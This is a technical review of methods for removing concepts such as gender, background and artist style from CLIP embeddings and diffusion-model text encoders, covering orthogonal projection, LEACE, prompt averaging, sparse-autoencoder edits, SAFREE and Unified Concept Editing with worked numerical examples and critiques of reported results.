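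The argument about negation has a similar weakness. Kang and colleagues derive that the ideal vector for "not chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". "Not chair" and "not penguin" would then be no more similar than "chair" and "penguin", although many images fit both negated captions.

A different choice of vectors avoids this. Let "chair" be (1, 0, 0) and "penguin" (0, 1, 0), for images and texts alike, and let "not chair" be (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not penguin" (0, −0.6, 0.8). All four have length 1. The two negated texts have a cosine of 0.64, while "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0. "Not chair" has a cosine of −0.6 with "chair" and 0 with "penguin". These vectors satisfy the paper's three negation requirements, so the requirements can be met on the unit sphere. They do so because negation reverses the concept and adds a shared direction, which no additive model can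 do.

Cosine matching does have a firm limit if the image embeddings are additive. Consider the query "exactly one of an umbrella and a dog". Additivity means that the image with both and the image with neither have the same vector sum as the two images with one each. Whatever vector we choose for the text, its scores must satisfy

$$s_{\text{both}}+s_{\text{neither}}=s_{\text{umbrella}}+s_{\text{dog}}.$$

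The two images with one object therefore can't both outscore the other two. Avoiding this limit requires interactions in the image embeddings or a different scoring method.

Kang and colleagues instead keep the vectors for all text tokens and image patches, compute the cosine between every token and every patch, and train a small network to compute a score from the resulting grid. For words such as "left" and "not", they replace the row of cosines with a fixed pattern. Compared with the version of CLIP they started with, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a CLEVR binding test where guessing scores 25%.

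The gains came with worse performance on ordinary search. Alshehri and colleagues found that this method placed the right MSCOCO image among the first five for 34.6% of captions, compared with 55.3% for a smaller version of CLIP using plain cosine similarity.

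## Finding and removing a concept in a text embedding

A single direction may be enough to remove one concept from a caption's embedding, even though a sum of concepts can't represent everything in the caption. For example, we might want "a photo of a doctor" to match photographs of women and men equally well, or a waterbird caption to match photographs of the bird equally well with or without water behind it. Researchers usually find a vector for the unwanted concept and subtract each embedding's component along it.

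Removing a concept often improves worst-group accuracy, in some tests by more than 20 points. But it can also delete other information that was wanted, and sometimes it makes a bias worse. "Removed" has several meanings. For example, a concept may stop affecting CLIP's scores even though a simple classifier can still detect it in the embeddings.

### Finding the direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to subtract one prompt's embedding from another's, such as "a photo of a female doctor" from "a photo of a male doctor". This assumes that the prompts differ only in gender and that the difference would be the same for other professions. The second assumption is additivity. In our four-phrase example, the difference between blue and red was twice as long for cars as for houses, so a single pair can be misleading.

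Averaging over many phrases, as ideal words do, evens out such differences, but only if the prompts are balanced. If we embedded just "red car" and "blue house", the difference would be (2, −1), which mostly separates cars from houses. Removing that direction would delete 82% of the squared length of the step between house and car, but only 20% for the step between blue and red.

Real prompts can easily lead to the same mistake, because descriptions of lakes mention ducks more often than descriptions of forests do. With text, we can avoid this by writing prompts for every combination of animal and place, including ducks in forests, but labelled photographs are harder to balance.

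The choice of word for each group matters too, since "man", "gentleman" and "boy" have different connotations. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write several versions of each prompt, such as "a photo of a man doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor", and averages their embeddings.

With many pairs of prompts, we can also compute the principal components of the differences. This suits concepts such as race or age, which have several values and may need several directions. It assumes that the unwanted concept causes most of the variation among the differences. We mustn't centre the differences first, because that would subtract the step they share.

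The weights of a linear probe trained to detect the concept provide another vector. This vector is good for detecting the concept but may be poor for removing it. Suppose two groups of embeddings differ on average by (1, 0), and within each group the two coordinates each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The weights of a least-squares probe then point along (1, −0.5), because the second coordinate helps cancel noise in the first. If we remove this direction from the embeddings, the groups still differ on average by (0.2, 0.4), and a new probe can tell them apart.

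Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, repeatedly trains a probe and removes the directions it uses. *LEACE* (2023) tested it by trying to erase part of speech from the language model BERT's representations. After 20 rounds, the method had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Removing the differences between the mean representations of the parts of speech took only 17 dimensions.

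A direction found with some prompts may not fit others. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, tested this with prompts for 100 professions. They fitted a matrix that shrinks the difference between the male and female versions of a prompt, using 80 of the professions. For the other 20, the average distance between the two versions fell from 0.54 to 0.16. If the step were the same for every profession, less than 0.01 would have remained. Most of the step therefore carries over to new professions, but about 9% of its squared length does not. (They fitted this matrix for an image generator, but the distances are between text embeddings.)

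### Orthogonal projection

If $w$ is a concept direction of length 1, orthogonal projection removes it from a text embedding $u$ by

$$Pu = u-(w\cdot u)\,w,\qquad P=I-ww^\top.$$

For several directions, we put them in the columns of a matrix $A$ and use $P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$, which removes everything in their span.

The matrix $P$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. For any image embedding $v$, this means that

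$$(Pu)\cdot v = u\cdot(Pv) = (Pu)\cdot(Pv).$$

Editing only the text therefore gives the same dot product as editing only the image, or both. An image's component along $w$ no longer contributes to its score, even though the image embedding still contains it. For classification, this means we can edit a few caption embeddings once instead of editing millions of image embeddings.

Rescaling an edited text embedding to length 1 doesn't change the ranking in a search with one query, because it multiplies every image's score by the same number. It can change the label in classification, because the edited caption embeddings can have different lengths, so their scores are multiplied by different numbers. Suppose the edited embeddings for two classes have lengths 0.80 and 0.95, and an image scores 0.20 and 0.22 against them. After rescaling, the scores are 0.25 and 0.23, so the label changes from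 the second class to the first.

A search can still favour one group after we remove the direction $w$ from the query, because the image embeddings all have unit length. A photograph with a component of 0.6 along $w$ has a length of only 0.8 in the remaining directions, so it scores 20% lower than a photograph that has no component along $w$ but otherwise points the same way. To prevent this, we have to project the images as well and rescale them to unit length. Classification doesn't have this problem, because an image's scores for all captions shrink by the same factor.

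Lian and colleagues argue that editing only the text embeddings or only the image embeddings may not be enough, because both encode bias. The formula for CLIP's scores shows that removing a direction from the text embeddings is enough to remove its effect on the scores, apart from the effects of rescaling. But editing the text makes no difference if someone compares images with one another or trains a classifier on them. The direction may also miss part of the concept. Text and image probes for binding pointed in quite different directions, and the same could be true of gender or backgrounds.

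### What projection deletes

Projection removes everything along $w$, including anything we wanted to keep. If the unwanted direction is (1, 0) and the embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0, 0.8). This deletes 36% of the squared length. In general, the share deleted is the square of the cosine between the embedding and the unwanted direction. Rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1), which still lacks the deleted part and has a cosine of 0.8 with the original embedding.

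This makes it risky to project out whole prompts instead of differences between them. Chuang and colleagues compared class prompts with prompts that described only the unwanted attribute, and found cosines of 0.77 to 0.85 for CelebA and 0.65 to 0.75 for Waterbirds. By the same rule, projecting out the attribute prompts would remove at least 69% of the squared length of each CelebA class prompt and at least 49% for Waterbirds. Much of this must be the component that all text embeddings share. Removing that component has little effect on the choice between classes, but the projection also removes any class information in the span of the attribute prompts.

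The danger is greater if the prompts also name the class, as Lian and colleagues explain. Suppose "male doctor" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and "female doctor" has (−0.6, 0.8). Projecting out both vectors removes the whole plane, including everything about doctors. Projecting out only their difference, (1.2, 0), leaves the second coordinate, which the two prompts share, unchanged.

Chuang and colleagues also saw evidence of bias in these cosines. One Waterbirds class prompt had a cosine of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while the other had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. But the word "landbird" contains "land", so some of the similarity may come from the wording.

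### Calibrated projection and averaging

To make the projection less dependent on a few prompts, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the unwanted attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They look for a matrix $P$ that stays close to $P_0$ and brings the two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ of each pair together:

$$\min_P\ \lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2,$$

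where $S$ is the set of pairs. If $d_{ij}=z_i-z_j$ is the difference within a pair and $C$ is the average of $d_{ij}d_{ij}^\top$ over all the pairs, the solution is

$$P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda C)^{-1}.$$

The inverse matrix shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ. If every pair differs by the same vector $d$, the matrix divides the component along $d$ by $1+\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2$. With the default $\lambda=1000$ and a difference of length 0.5, 0.4% of that component remains. A direction in which only one pair differs shrinks much less.

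This inverse has a second interpretation. Applied to the embedding of "a photo of a doctor", it finds a nearby vector whose similarities to the male and female versions of the caption are almost equal. Increasing $\lambda$ brings the two similarities closer together. This guarantee applies only to captions. Photographs of male and female doctors can still have unequal scores because they may differ in other directions.

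Trager and colleagues tried something simpler. They embed each class together with every value of the unwanted attribute and average:

$$u_y=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}u_{(y,a)}.$$

For waterbirds, this means averaging the embeddings of each class's captions with land and water backgrounds. The average is the ideal word for the class, up to a constant shift. If the embeddings are additive, the background parts are the same for both classes and cancel when we compare their scores.

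Averaging doesn't delete any direction, so it avoids the information loss that projection can cause, but it is less certain to remove the concept. The ideal word for "waterbird" may itself point partly towards water, perhaps because CLIP's training images mostly showed such birds on lakes, and averaging over the backgrounds named in the captions leaves that association in place.

### Worst-group accuracy in 2023

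Trager and colleagues compared these edits, which change only the text embeddings, on Waterbirds, where the background can mislead a classifier, and on CelebA, where the classifier has to tell blond from dark hair for both men and women. They took the first three rows of the table from Chuang and colleagues. The table gives percentages for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
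|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 45.3 | 84.4 | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 86.4 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 86.2 |
| Averaging | 64.6 | 88.0 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

Calibrated projection did best for the worst group on Waterbirds, and averaging did best on CelebA. Plain projection slightly hurt the worst group on CelebA. Averaging did well even though it needs no matrix and no setting for $\lambda$. Chuang and colleagues chose a large $\lambda$ after seeing that it raised worst-group accuracy, which gave their method some advantage on these benchmarks.

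The projection result for Waterbirds needs some caution because its accuracies, 61.4 and 86.4, also appear for a different encoder on CelebA in the table by Chuang and colleagues. This could be a coincidence, but one of the entries may be a copying error.

They also list results for methods that learn from labelled images. An ordinary linear classifier got only 28.3% of CelebA's worst group right, far below zero-shot CLIP. The best trained method scored 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. Averaging a few captions came within a point of that method on CelebA but was 22 points behind on Waterbirds.

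### Three kinds of removal

These accuracies show whether an edit improved CLIP's choices, but they don't show whether the concept is gone. We should keep three outcomes apart:

- The concept no longer affects a particular score.
- No linear probe can read the concept from the embeddings.
- No classifier of any kind can read it.

Projecting a direction out of the caption embeddings is meant to achieve the first outcome. It leaves image embeddings unchanged, so it can't achieve the other outcomes for them. Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" from image embeddings but tested the result only with zero-shot classifiers and linear probes, so we can't tell whether another classifier would still have detected the glasses.

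The second outcome has an exact condition. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. Suppose a probe predicts the group $Z$ from an embedding $x$ as $b+Mx$, and we train it with a convex loss $L$, such as the logistic loss. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[L(b+Mx,\,Z)\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\bigl[L(b+M\,\mathbb E[x\mid Z],\,Z)\bigr].$$

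The probe therefore can't do better than it would if we replaced each embedding with the mean of its group. If the means are equal, this replacement makes all the embeddings identical, so the probe can't do better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if the means differ, a small change in the weights lowers the logistic loss.

Removing the difference between two group means is thus enough to stop linear probes, and an orthogonal projection can do it. But *LEACE* derives an edit that changes the embeddings less. For two groups whose means differ by $\delta$, and for embeddings with overall mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

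$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction is calculated with the weights of a least-squares probe, which are better suited to measuring the concept. The edit then moves the embedding along the step between the groups, which is better suited to editing.

Suppose the overall mean is zero in the earlier example, where the step is (1, 0) and the probe direction is (1, −0.5). *LEACE* turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(0.5x_2,\,x_2)$, while orthogonal projection turns it into $(0,\,x_2)$. Both edits make the group means equal, but the average squared change is 0.75 for *LEACE* and 1 for projection, because *LEACE* keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

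However, the edited text $(0.5x_2,\,x_2)$ still has a component along (1, 0), so when we compare it with an image, the score depends on the image's component in that direction. *LEACE* can therefore prevent every linear probe on the text embeddings from detecting the concept without achieving the first outcome. Orthogonal projection would achieve that outcome for this direction.

When a small grid has fewer prompts than the embedding has dimensions, a probe can usually fit the prompts' labels exactly. *LEACE* then subtracts the ideal word for red from every red phrase and the ideal word for blue from every blue one. Its guarantee covers only the prompts it was fitted to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, so a direction fitted to twenty prompts may leave much of the concept in others.

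Nor does the second outcome imply the third. Suppose the red phrases are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the blue ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both colours have the mean (0, 0), so a logistic probe learns nothing. But a classifier that squares the first coordinate identifies every colour. (One could also draw a line by hand that puts three of the four phrases on the right side. The theorem concerns the convex losses used in training, and accuracy is not one of them.)

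If no classifier could read a concept from a set of image embeddings, then no caption's scores for those images could depend on that concept. None of the methods so far guarantees this. We can at best test such edits against several non-linear classifiers, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can prevent all non-linear classifiers from reading the concept while keeping the rest of the information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

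### When the concept goes with the class

Even with the linear guarantee, bias can return after a classifier is refitted. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. The average gap between how often a classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but raised the gap to 0.158.

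He et al. offer a likely explanation. The mean embeddings for women and men can be equal overall but still differ within a profession. They prove that when a concept such as gender is associated with a class such as profession, making the means equal both overall and within every class requires giving up the linear information about the class.

For example, suppose waterbirds make up 90% of the birds photographed on water in the Waterbirds dataset and 10% of those on land. A score that averages 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, whatever the background, then averages 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. A probe could use this difference to predict the background, so *LEACE* has to remove it. To do so while keeping a gap of 1 between waterbirds and landbirds on each background, it must lower the score by 0.8 for every photograph on water.

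| Photograph | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −0.8 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |

The two backgrounds now have the same average, 0.1. But the two most common kinds of photograph, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, are much closer together than before. Anyone who knows the kind of bird can still work out the background.

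He and colleagues tested for this leak in four image encoders, including CLIP's, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, and found that it persisted in all four after *LEACE*. For CLIP, they used vectors from before the final projection into the shared space, so the result doesn't directly apply to the embeddings that CLIP compares with text.

To fix this, they remove only the differences within each class. The kind of bird may still predict the background, but the embedding adds no further linear information about it, at least on the data used for fitting. The method therefore no longer guarantees that linear probes will fail to recover the background across the whole dataset.

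With text, a grid that contains every combination avoids the conflict, because colour and object are then unrelated. Some information about colour can still remain after subtraction. If we subtract the ideal words for the colours from our four phrases, "red car" and "blue car" become (3, 0.25) and (3, −0.25), while "red house" and "blue house" become (1, 2.25) and (1, 2.75). The two colours now have the same mean, but anyone who knows the object can still tell the colour from the interaction residuals.

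### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies often test image search instead of classification. They use a neutral query, such as "a photo of a smart person", and check whether one group dominates the results. The usual measure is MaxSkew. If $r_a$ is the share of group $a$ among the top 1,000 images and there are $|\mathcal A|$ groups,

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_a\ \log\frac{r_a}{1/|\mathcal A|}.$$

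An even split scores 0. With two genders, a score of 0.2 means that one of them makes up about 61% of the results.

Lian and colleagues try to limit how much projection changes an embedding. They split an embedding of length 1 into a part within the span of the attribute differences and a part perpendicular to it. Full projection removes the first part. They instead shrink it, keeping the whole vector at length 1, until the length of the first part equals 1 minus the cosine between the new and original embeddings. If the two parts start with lengths 0.6 and 0.8, this reduces the first to 0.13, and the result has a cosine of 0.87 with the original, compared with 0.80 after full projection.

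The method needs no training and works on text and image embeddings. Lian and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods in classification, search and image generation. There is a bound on how much the method can change the cosine between an image and a text, but it is loose. Even if only 1% of each embedding's squared length lies in the unwanted span, the bound allows the cosine to change by 0.20. A change of 0.05 can be decisive in CLIP, so experiments are needed to show that the method preserves accuracy.

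*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to find a direction in image embeddings. Its method, Select-and-Project, picks the SAE entries whose scores differ most between labelled photographs of women and men. It then trains a classifier on those scores, combines the matching encoder rows into one vector and projects that vector out of the image embeddings. Since the scores are linear functions of the embedding, the vector is the weight vector of a linear probe restricted to directions the SAE learned. Comparing it with an ordinary probe trained on the same photographs would show what the SAE adds.

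KL divergence measures how far the mix of genders in CelebA search results departs from the mix in the dataset, and is 0 when the two match. It was 0.114 for CLIP, 0.079 for Select-and-Project and 0.071 for the plain text projection of Chuang and colleagues, a figure taken from an earlier paper. Select-and-Project was therefore no better than plain projection. Its best result came from combining it with BendVLM, which computes a separate edit for each query. The combination scored 0.010, compared with 0.019 for BendVLM alone.

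Select-and-Project can remove more gender information, but CLIP then becomes worse at recognising hair colour. The version with a divergence of 0.079 interpolates the encoder weights before projecting, and it kept almost all of CLIP's ability to recognise hair colour. Without interpolation, the divergence fell to 0.035, but the worst-group AUC for hair colour fell from 0.755 to 0.629 (0.5 is chance).

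*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, February 2026) instead attaches an SAE to the text encoder, the image encoder or both. The method looks for SAE entries that are active for at least 90% of the examples from one group but not for the other groups, sets the strongest ones to zero and mixes the rebuilt vector with the original. The table gives MaxSkew for gender, multiplied by 100, for CLIP ViT-B/16 on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. The columns are four sets of queries.

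| Edit | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Text projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| BendVLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| SAE, text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| SAE, images | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| SAE, both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |

Editing the text with an SAE worked better than editing the images or editing both. With a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, editing the images worked best, so these results don't support a general rule about which side to edit.

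Most surprisingly, plain projection made the results for stereotypes much more skewed. Its score of 52.0 corresponds to about 84% of one gender, compared with 69% without any edit. This can happen, for example, when a query has two gender-related components that partly cancel. Suppose men's photographs average 0.1 higher than women's in each of two coordinates, and the query's values there are −0.3 and 0.4. Men's photographs then score 0.01 higher on average. Removing only the first coordinate raises that difference to 0.04.

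*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues against applying the same edit to every query. A search for a goldfish doesn't need a gender correction, and a search for "a female doctor" would be made worse by one. In the paper's tests with ViT-B/16, the gender edit of Chuang and colleagues lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 65.1%. It also raised MaxSkew on UTKFace, another face dataset, from 0.114 to 0.179.

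One debiasing method first finds the image that best matches the query. If that image is almost as similar to a set of prompts about gender or age as it is to the query, the method corrects for that attribute. It finds the attribute's directions by applying PCA to the differences between each group's mean embedding and the overall mean. It then updates the encoder for that query alone, rewarding matches to the query and a balanced mix of groups, and resets the encoder afterwards. The method reduced MaxSkew on UTKFace to 0.051.

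ImageNet accuracy rose to 70.4%, above that of the original model. Correcting only selected queries can't by itself explain an improvement over no correction. The gain may come partly from ViT-L/14, the larger version of CLIP that provides the reward for matching the query. Applying an ordinary projection only to the queries that the test selects would show how much the selection contributes.

### Two biases at once

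Most of these experiments remove one known bias at a time. *WRING Out The Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) reports that projecting out one bias can amplify others that nobody considered, and proposes rotating embeddings instead.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues ran a direct test with two biases in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (October 2026). They used UrbanCars, an image dataset in which both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. They edited CLIP's image embeddings and then trained a linear classifier on them.

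Mertia and colleagues mainly tested methods that get the name of the bias from a language model. *PRISM* (Molahasani et al.), for example, uses a language model to describe scenes with likely biases and learns a projection that reduces those biases. Its variant PRISM-mini uses an orthogonal projection. Mertia and colleagues also ran both methods with prompts that named the two actual biases. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

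| Method | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | 81.2 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | 61.5 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, true biases named | 67.9 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, true biases named | 76.6 | 21.0 |

Every edited version did worse than the plain classifier, even when the prompts named the right biases. The worst-group figures are all multiples of 1/62, so the group may have had only 62 images. If so, the plain classifier got 24 of them right and the best edited version in the table got 13. Such a small group would make the size of the gap uncertain, but the fall in overall accuracy also suggests that editing made the classifier worse.

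The result depends on training a classifier. In zero-shot classification, which uses captions instead of a trained classifier, worst-group accuracy was 0% for CLIP and 30.7% for PRISM with the true biases. An edit can therefore improve zero-shot classification and still harm a classifier trained on labelled images.

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two biases overlap. The text directions for the background and the second object had a cosine of 0.58, so removing one leaves about two-thirds of the squared length of the other. But overlap can't be the full explanation when the prompts name both biases, because projecting out the span of two directions removes both, however much they overlap. Their other suggestion, that the edits also delete information about the cars, fits the lower overall accuracy better. The text directions may also miss part of what distinguishes the backgrounds and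 objects in the images.

One proposed method finds biases in the image embeddings themselves. Images of different classes that CLIP places very close together usually share a background or an object. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the closest such pairs shared at least one of the two, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a linear map that pushes the close pairs apart, which requires class labels but no name for the bias. Its reported worst-group accuracy is 81.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method.

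## Editing concepts in the text encoders of image generators

The edits in the last section change one vector for each caption, but early versions of Stable Diffusion don't use that vector. They take the state of every token in the prompt as input, and several of those states can contain information about the same concept. Editing along a gender direction that works on text embeddings may therefore have little effect on the generated images.

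Researchers have tried editing the token states, the weights that process them, and the text input during image generation. Some of these edits suppress an object or an artist's style almost completely. But later tests have often found weaker effects than the original papers reported, and newer generators no longer rely on CLIP alone.

### How a generator reads the prompt

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step, the image network consults the prompt through layers called cross-attention, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, set out as follows. Each layer turns the token state $c_i$ into a key and a value,

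$$k_i=W_k c_i,\qquad v_i=W_v c_i.$$

Each position in the image has a query $q$ and receives the weighted average $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$ and the weight $a_i$ grows with $\exp(q\cdot k_i)$. The keys determine how much attention each token gets, and the values determine what it contributes. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) has a language model write programs that edit the matrices used to compute the keys and values. It counts 32 of these matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4, two for each of 16 layers.

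CLIP's mask lets each token state depend on earlier tokens. In "a photo of a doctor at work", the states at "work" and at the end-of-text marker can therefore both contain information about the doctor. Suppose that, at one position in the image, the attention weights are 0.5 for "doctor" and 0.3 for the end marker, and that the value vectors of these tokens have components of 1 and 0.8 along a direction for "male". The weighted sum of the components is 0.74. If we remove the component from "doctor" alone, 0.24 remains, about a third of the original sum.

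CLIP multiplies the end-of-text state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the text embedding it compares with images, but Stable Diffusion reads the token states from before this multiplication. A direction $w$ that represents gender in text embeddings therefore has to be translated before we can use it on those states. Since $w\cdot(Wh)=(W^\top w)\cdot h$, the corresponding direction for the end-of-text state is $W^\top w$. But CLIP never applies $W$ to the other token states in training, so $W^\top w$ need not represent gender in the state for the token "doctor".

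### An SAE edit for gender bias

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for a gender direction in the token states. Their method, SAE Debias, is meant to make prompts about occupations produce images with a more even mix of men and women.

The SAE was trained on 257,478 short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations and a gender inferred from its pronouns. The SAE learned to reconstruct the hidden state at the end-of-text token in the text encoder's second-to-last layer.

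For each occupation $P$, they averaged the SAE's activations over the men's biographies and over the women's, and took the difference:

$$\Delta h^{(P)}=\mu^{(P)}_{\text{male}}-\mu^{(P)}_{\text{female}}.$$

Given the prompt "a photo of a person who works as a physician", the method takes the state $z$ at "physician" in the same layer and shifts it:

$$z' = z+\gamma\,W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta h^{(P)}.$$

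Here $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the SAE's dictionary directions and $\gamma$ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the method mixes the stored directions, giving more weight to those that best match the job token's activations. Image generation then proceeds as usual.

As written, this formula always moves the state towards the average for women. That makes sense for an occupation that the generator draws mostly as men, but for nurses it would worsen the imbalance unless $\gamma$ changed sign. Wu and colleagues describe only negative values of $\gamma$.

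It's also unclear what the SAE adds. Its decoder is linear, so $W_{\text{dec}}\Delta h^{(P)}$ is the difference between the average reconstructed states for men and women. If the SAE reconstructs states accurately, this is close to the difference between the original averages, which can be computed without an SAE. The study doesn't test that simpler edit.

To measure bias, Wu and colleagues generated ten images for each of 83 occupations and used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to label the gender in each. Their skew score is the share of images showing the more common gender for each occupation, averaged across occupations. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit lowered the score from 85.18% to 83.49%, or from 707 of the 830 images to 693. Picking each gender at random with equal odds would score about 62%, since ten images rarely split evenly, so the edit closed about 7%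 of the gap between the original score and random chance. Wu and colleagues report no error bars for skew, and new random seeds could plausibly produce a difference of 14 images.

The edit did little harm on this model. When the prompt named a gender, the share of images showing the wrong one fell from 0.84% to 0.06%. The Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images vary in content, fell from 16.10 to 15.72.

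On SDXL, a larger version, skew fell by over 6%, but the Inception Score dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. Before the edit, SDXL made no gender errors on prompts that specified a gender. After it, a score combining the overall error rate with the gap between men and women rose from 0 to 1.81. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves image quality, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower Inception Score on SDXL.

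The study tested the choice of token once, by computing the direction from the end-of-text state instead of the job token. Skew on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was then 86.14% rather than 81.93%, but the difference was under one percentage point on versions 1.4 and 2.1, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of token matters.

The calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues gave erratic results in the same comparison. On version 1.4, 99.64% of the images for prompts about a woman showed a man. On version 2.1, the projection got the gender wrong for about 11% of the prompts that specified it, but its skew was 76.57%, lower than the 82.53% for SAE Debias. This contradicts the study's claim that SAE Debias has the best skew on every model.

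### Projecting token states away from a concept

SAFREE, a method that Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SAFREE*, applies orthogonal projection to selected tokens. Phrases that describe the unwanted concept supply the columns of a matrix, and $P_C$ projects onto their span. To find the tokens responsible for the concept, SAFREE averages all the token states except the $i$-th, giving $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how much of this average lies outside the span:

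$$d_i=\lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert.$$

If leaving out "Gogh" moves the average away from the concept of Van Gogh's style, that token was probably contributing to the concept. SAFREE flags token $i$ when $d_i$, the average's distance from the concept with that token left out, is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens.

It then replaces the flagged state $p$ with $P_I(I-P_C)\,p$, where $P_I$ projects onto the span of the averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. Applying $P_I$ is meant to keep the new state similar to the rest of the prompt, but it can bring part of the concept back. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0), the prompt's averages lie along (1, 1), and the token state is (1, 1). Removing the concept gives (0, 1), and projecting onto the prompt's span gives (0.5, 0.5), which restores half of the removed component.

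*InGuard* (2026), a newer system from Alibaba, applies the projections in the opposite order. In the example, the result is (0, 1), which contains none of the concept but lies outside the prompt's span. Here, only the zero vector contains none of the concept and also lies within the span.

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by asking GPT-4o to pick the artist whose style each image showed. When SAFREE was set to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised 35% of the Van Gogh images, down from 95%. Recognition of other famous artists, such as Picasso and Rembrandt, fell from 95% to 85%. When SAFREE was set to remove the style of Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, recognition fell from 80% to 40% for McKernan and from 83% to 78% for the other modern artists.

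SAFREE's results can't be attributed to the projection alone, because the method also limits the edit to some of the denoising steps and dampens some coarse image features.

The hard threshold is a weakness because a token just above it gets the full projection and one just below it gets none. *InGuard* mixes the old and new states, using a weight that rises smoothly and equals one half at the threshold. It also replaces each token and encodes the prompt again, whereas a plain average over the remaining states still includes information they absorbed from the missing token. *InGuard* still treats the resulting distance as a rough guide, since changing one word alters the states of others.

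A token may be close to both unwanted and acceptable concepts, or to neither. *PurifyGen* (2025) therefore measures each token's distance from a span of unwanted concepts and from a span of acceptable ones, and treats the token as risky if it is at least as close to the unwanted span as to the acceptable one.

### Changing the weights that read the text

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, leaves the prompt alone and changes $W_k$ and $W_v$ once. To erase an artist with token state $c_i$, we choose a replacement $c_i^*$, such as the state for "art". The new matrix $W$ should give for $c_i$ what the old matrix gave for $c_i^*$, and should treat a list of other concepts $c_j$ as before:

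$$\min_W\ \sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2.$$

The set $E$ contains the concepts to edit and $P$ the ones to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

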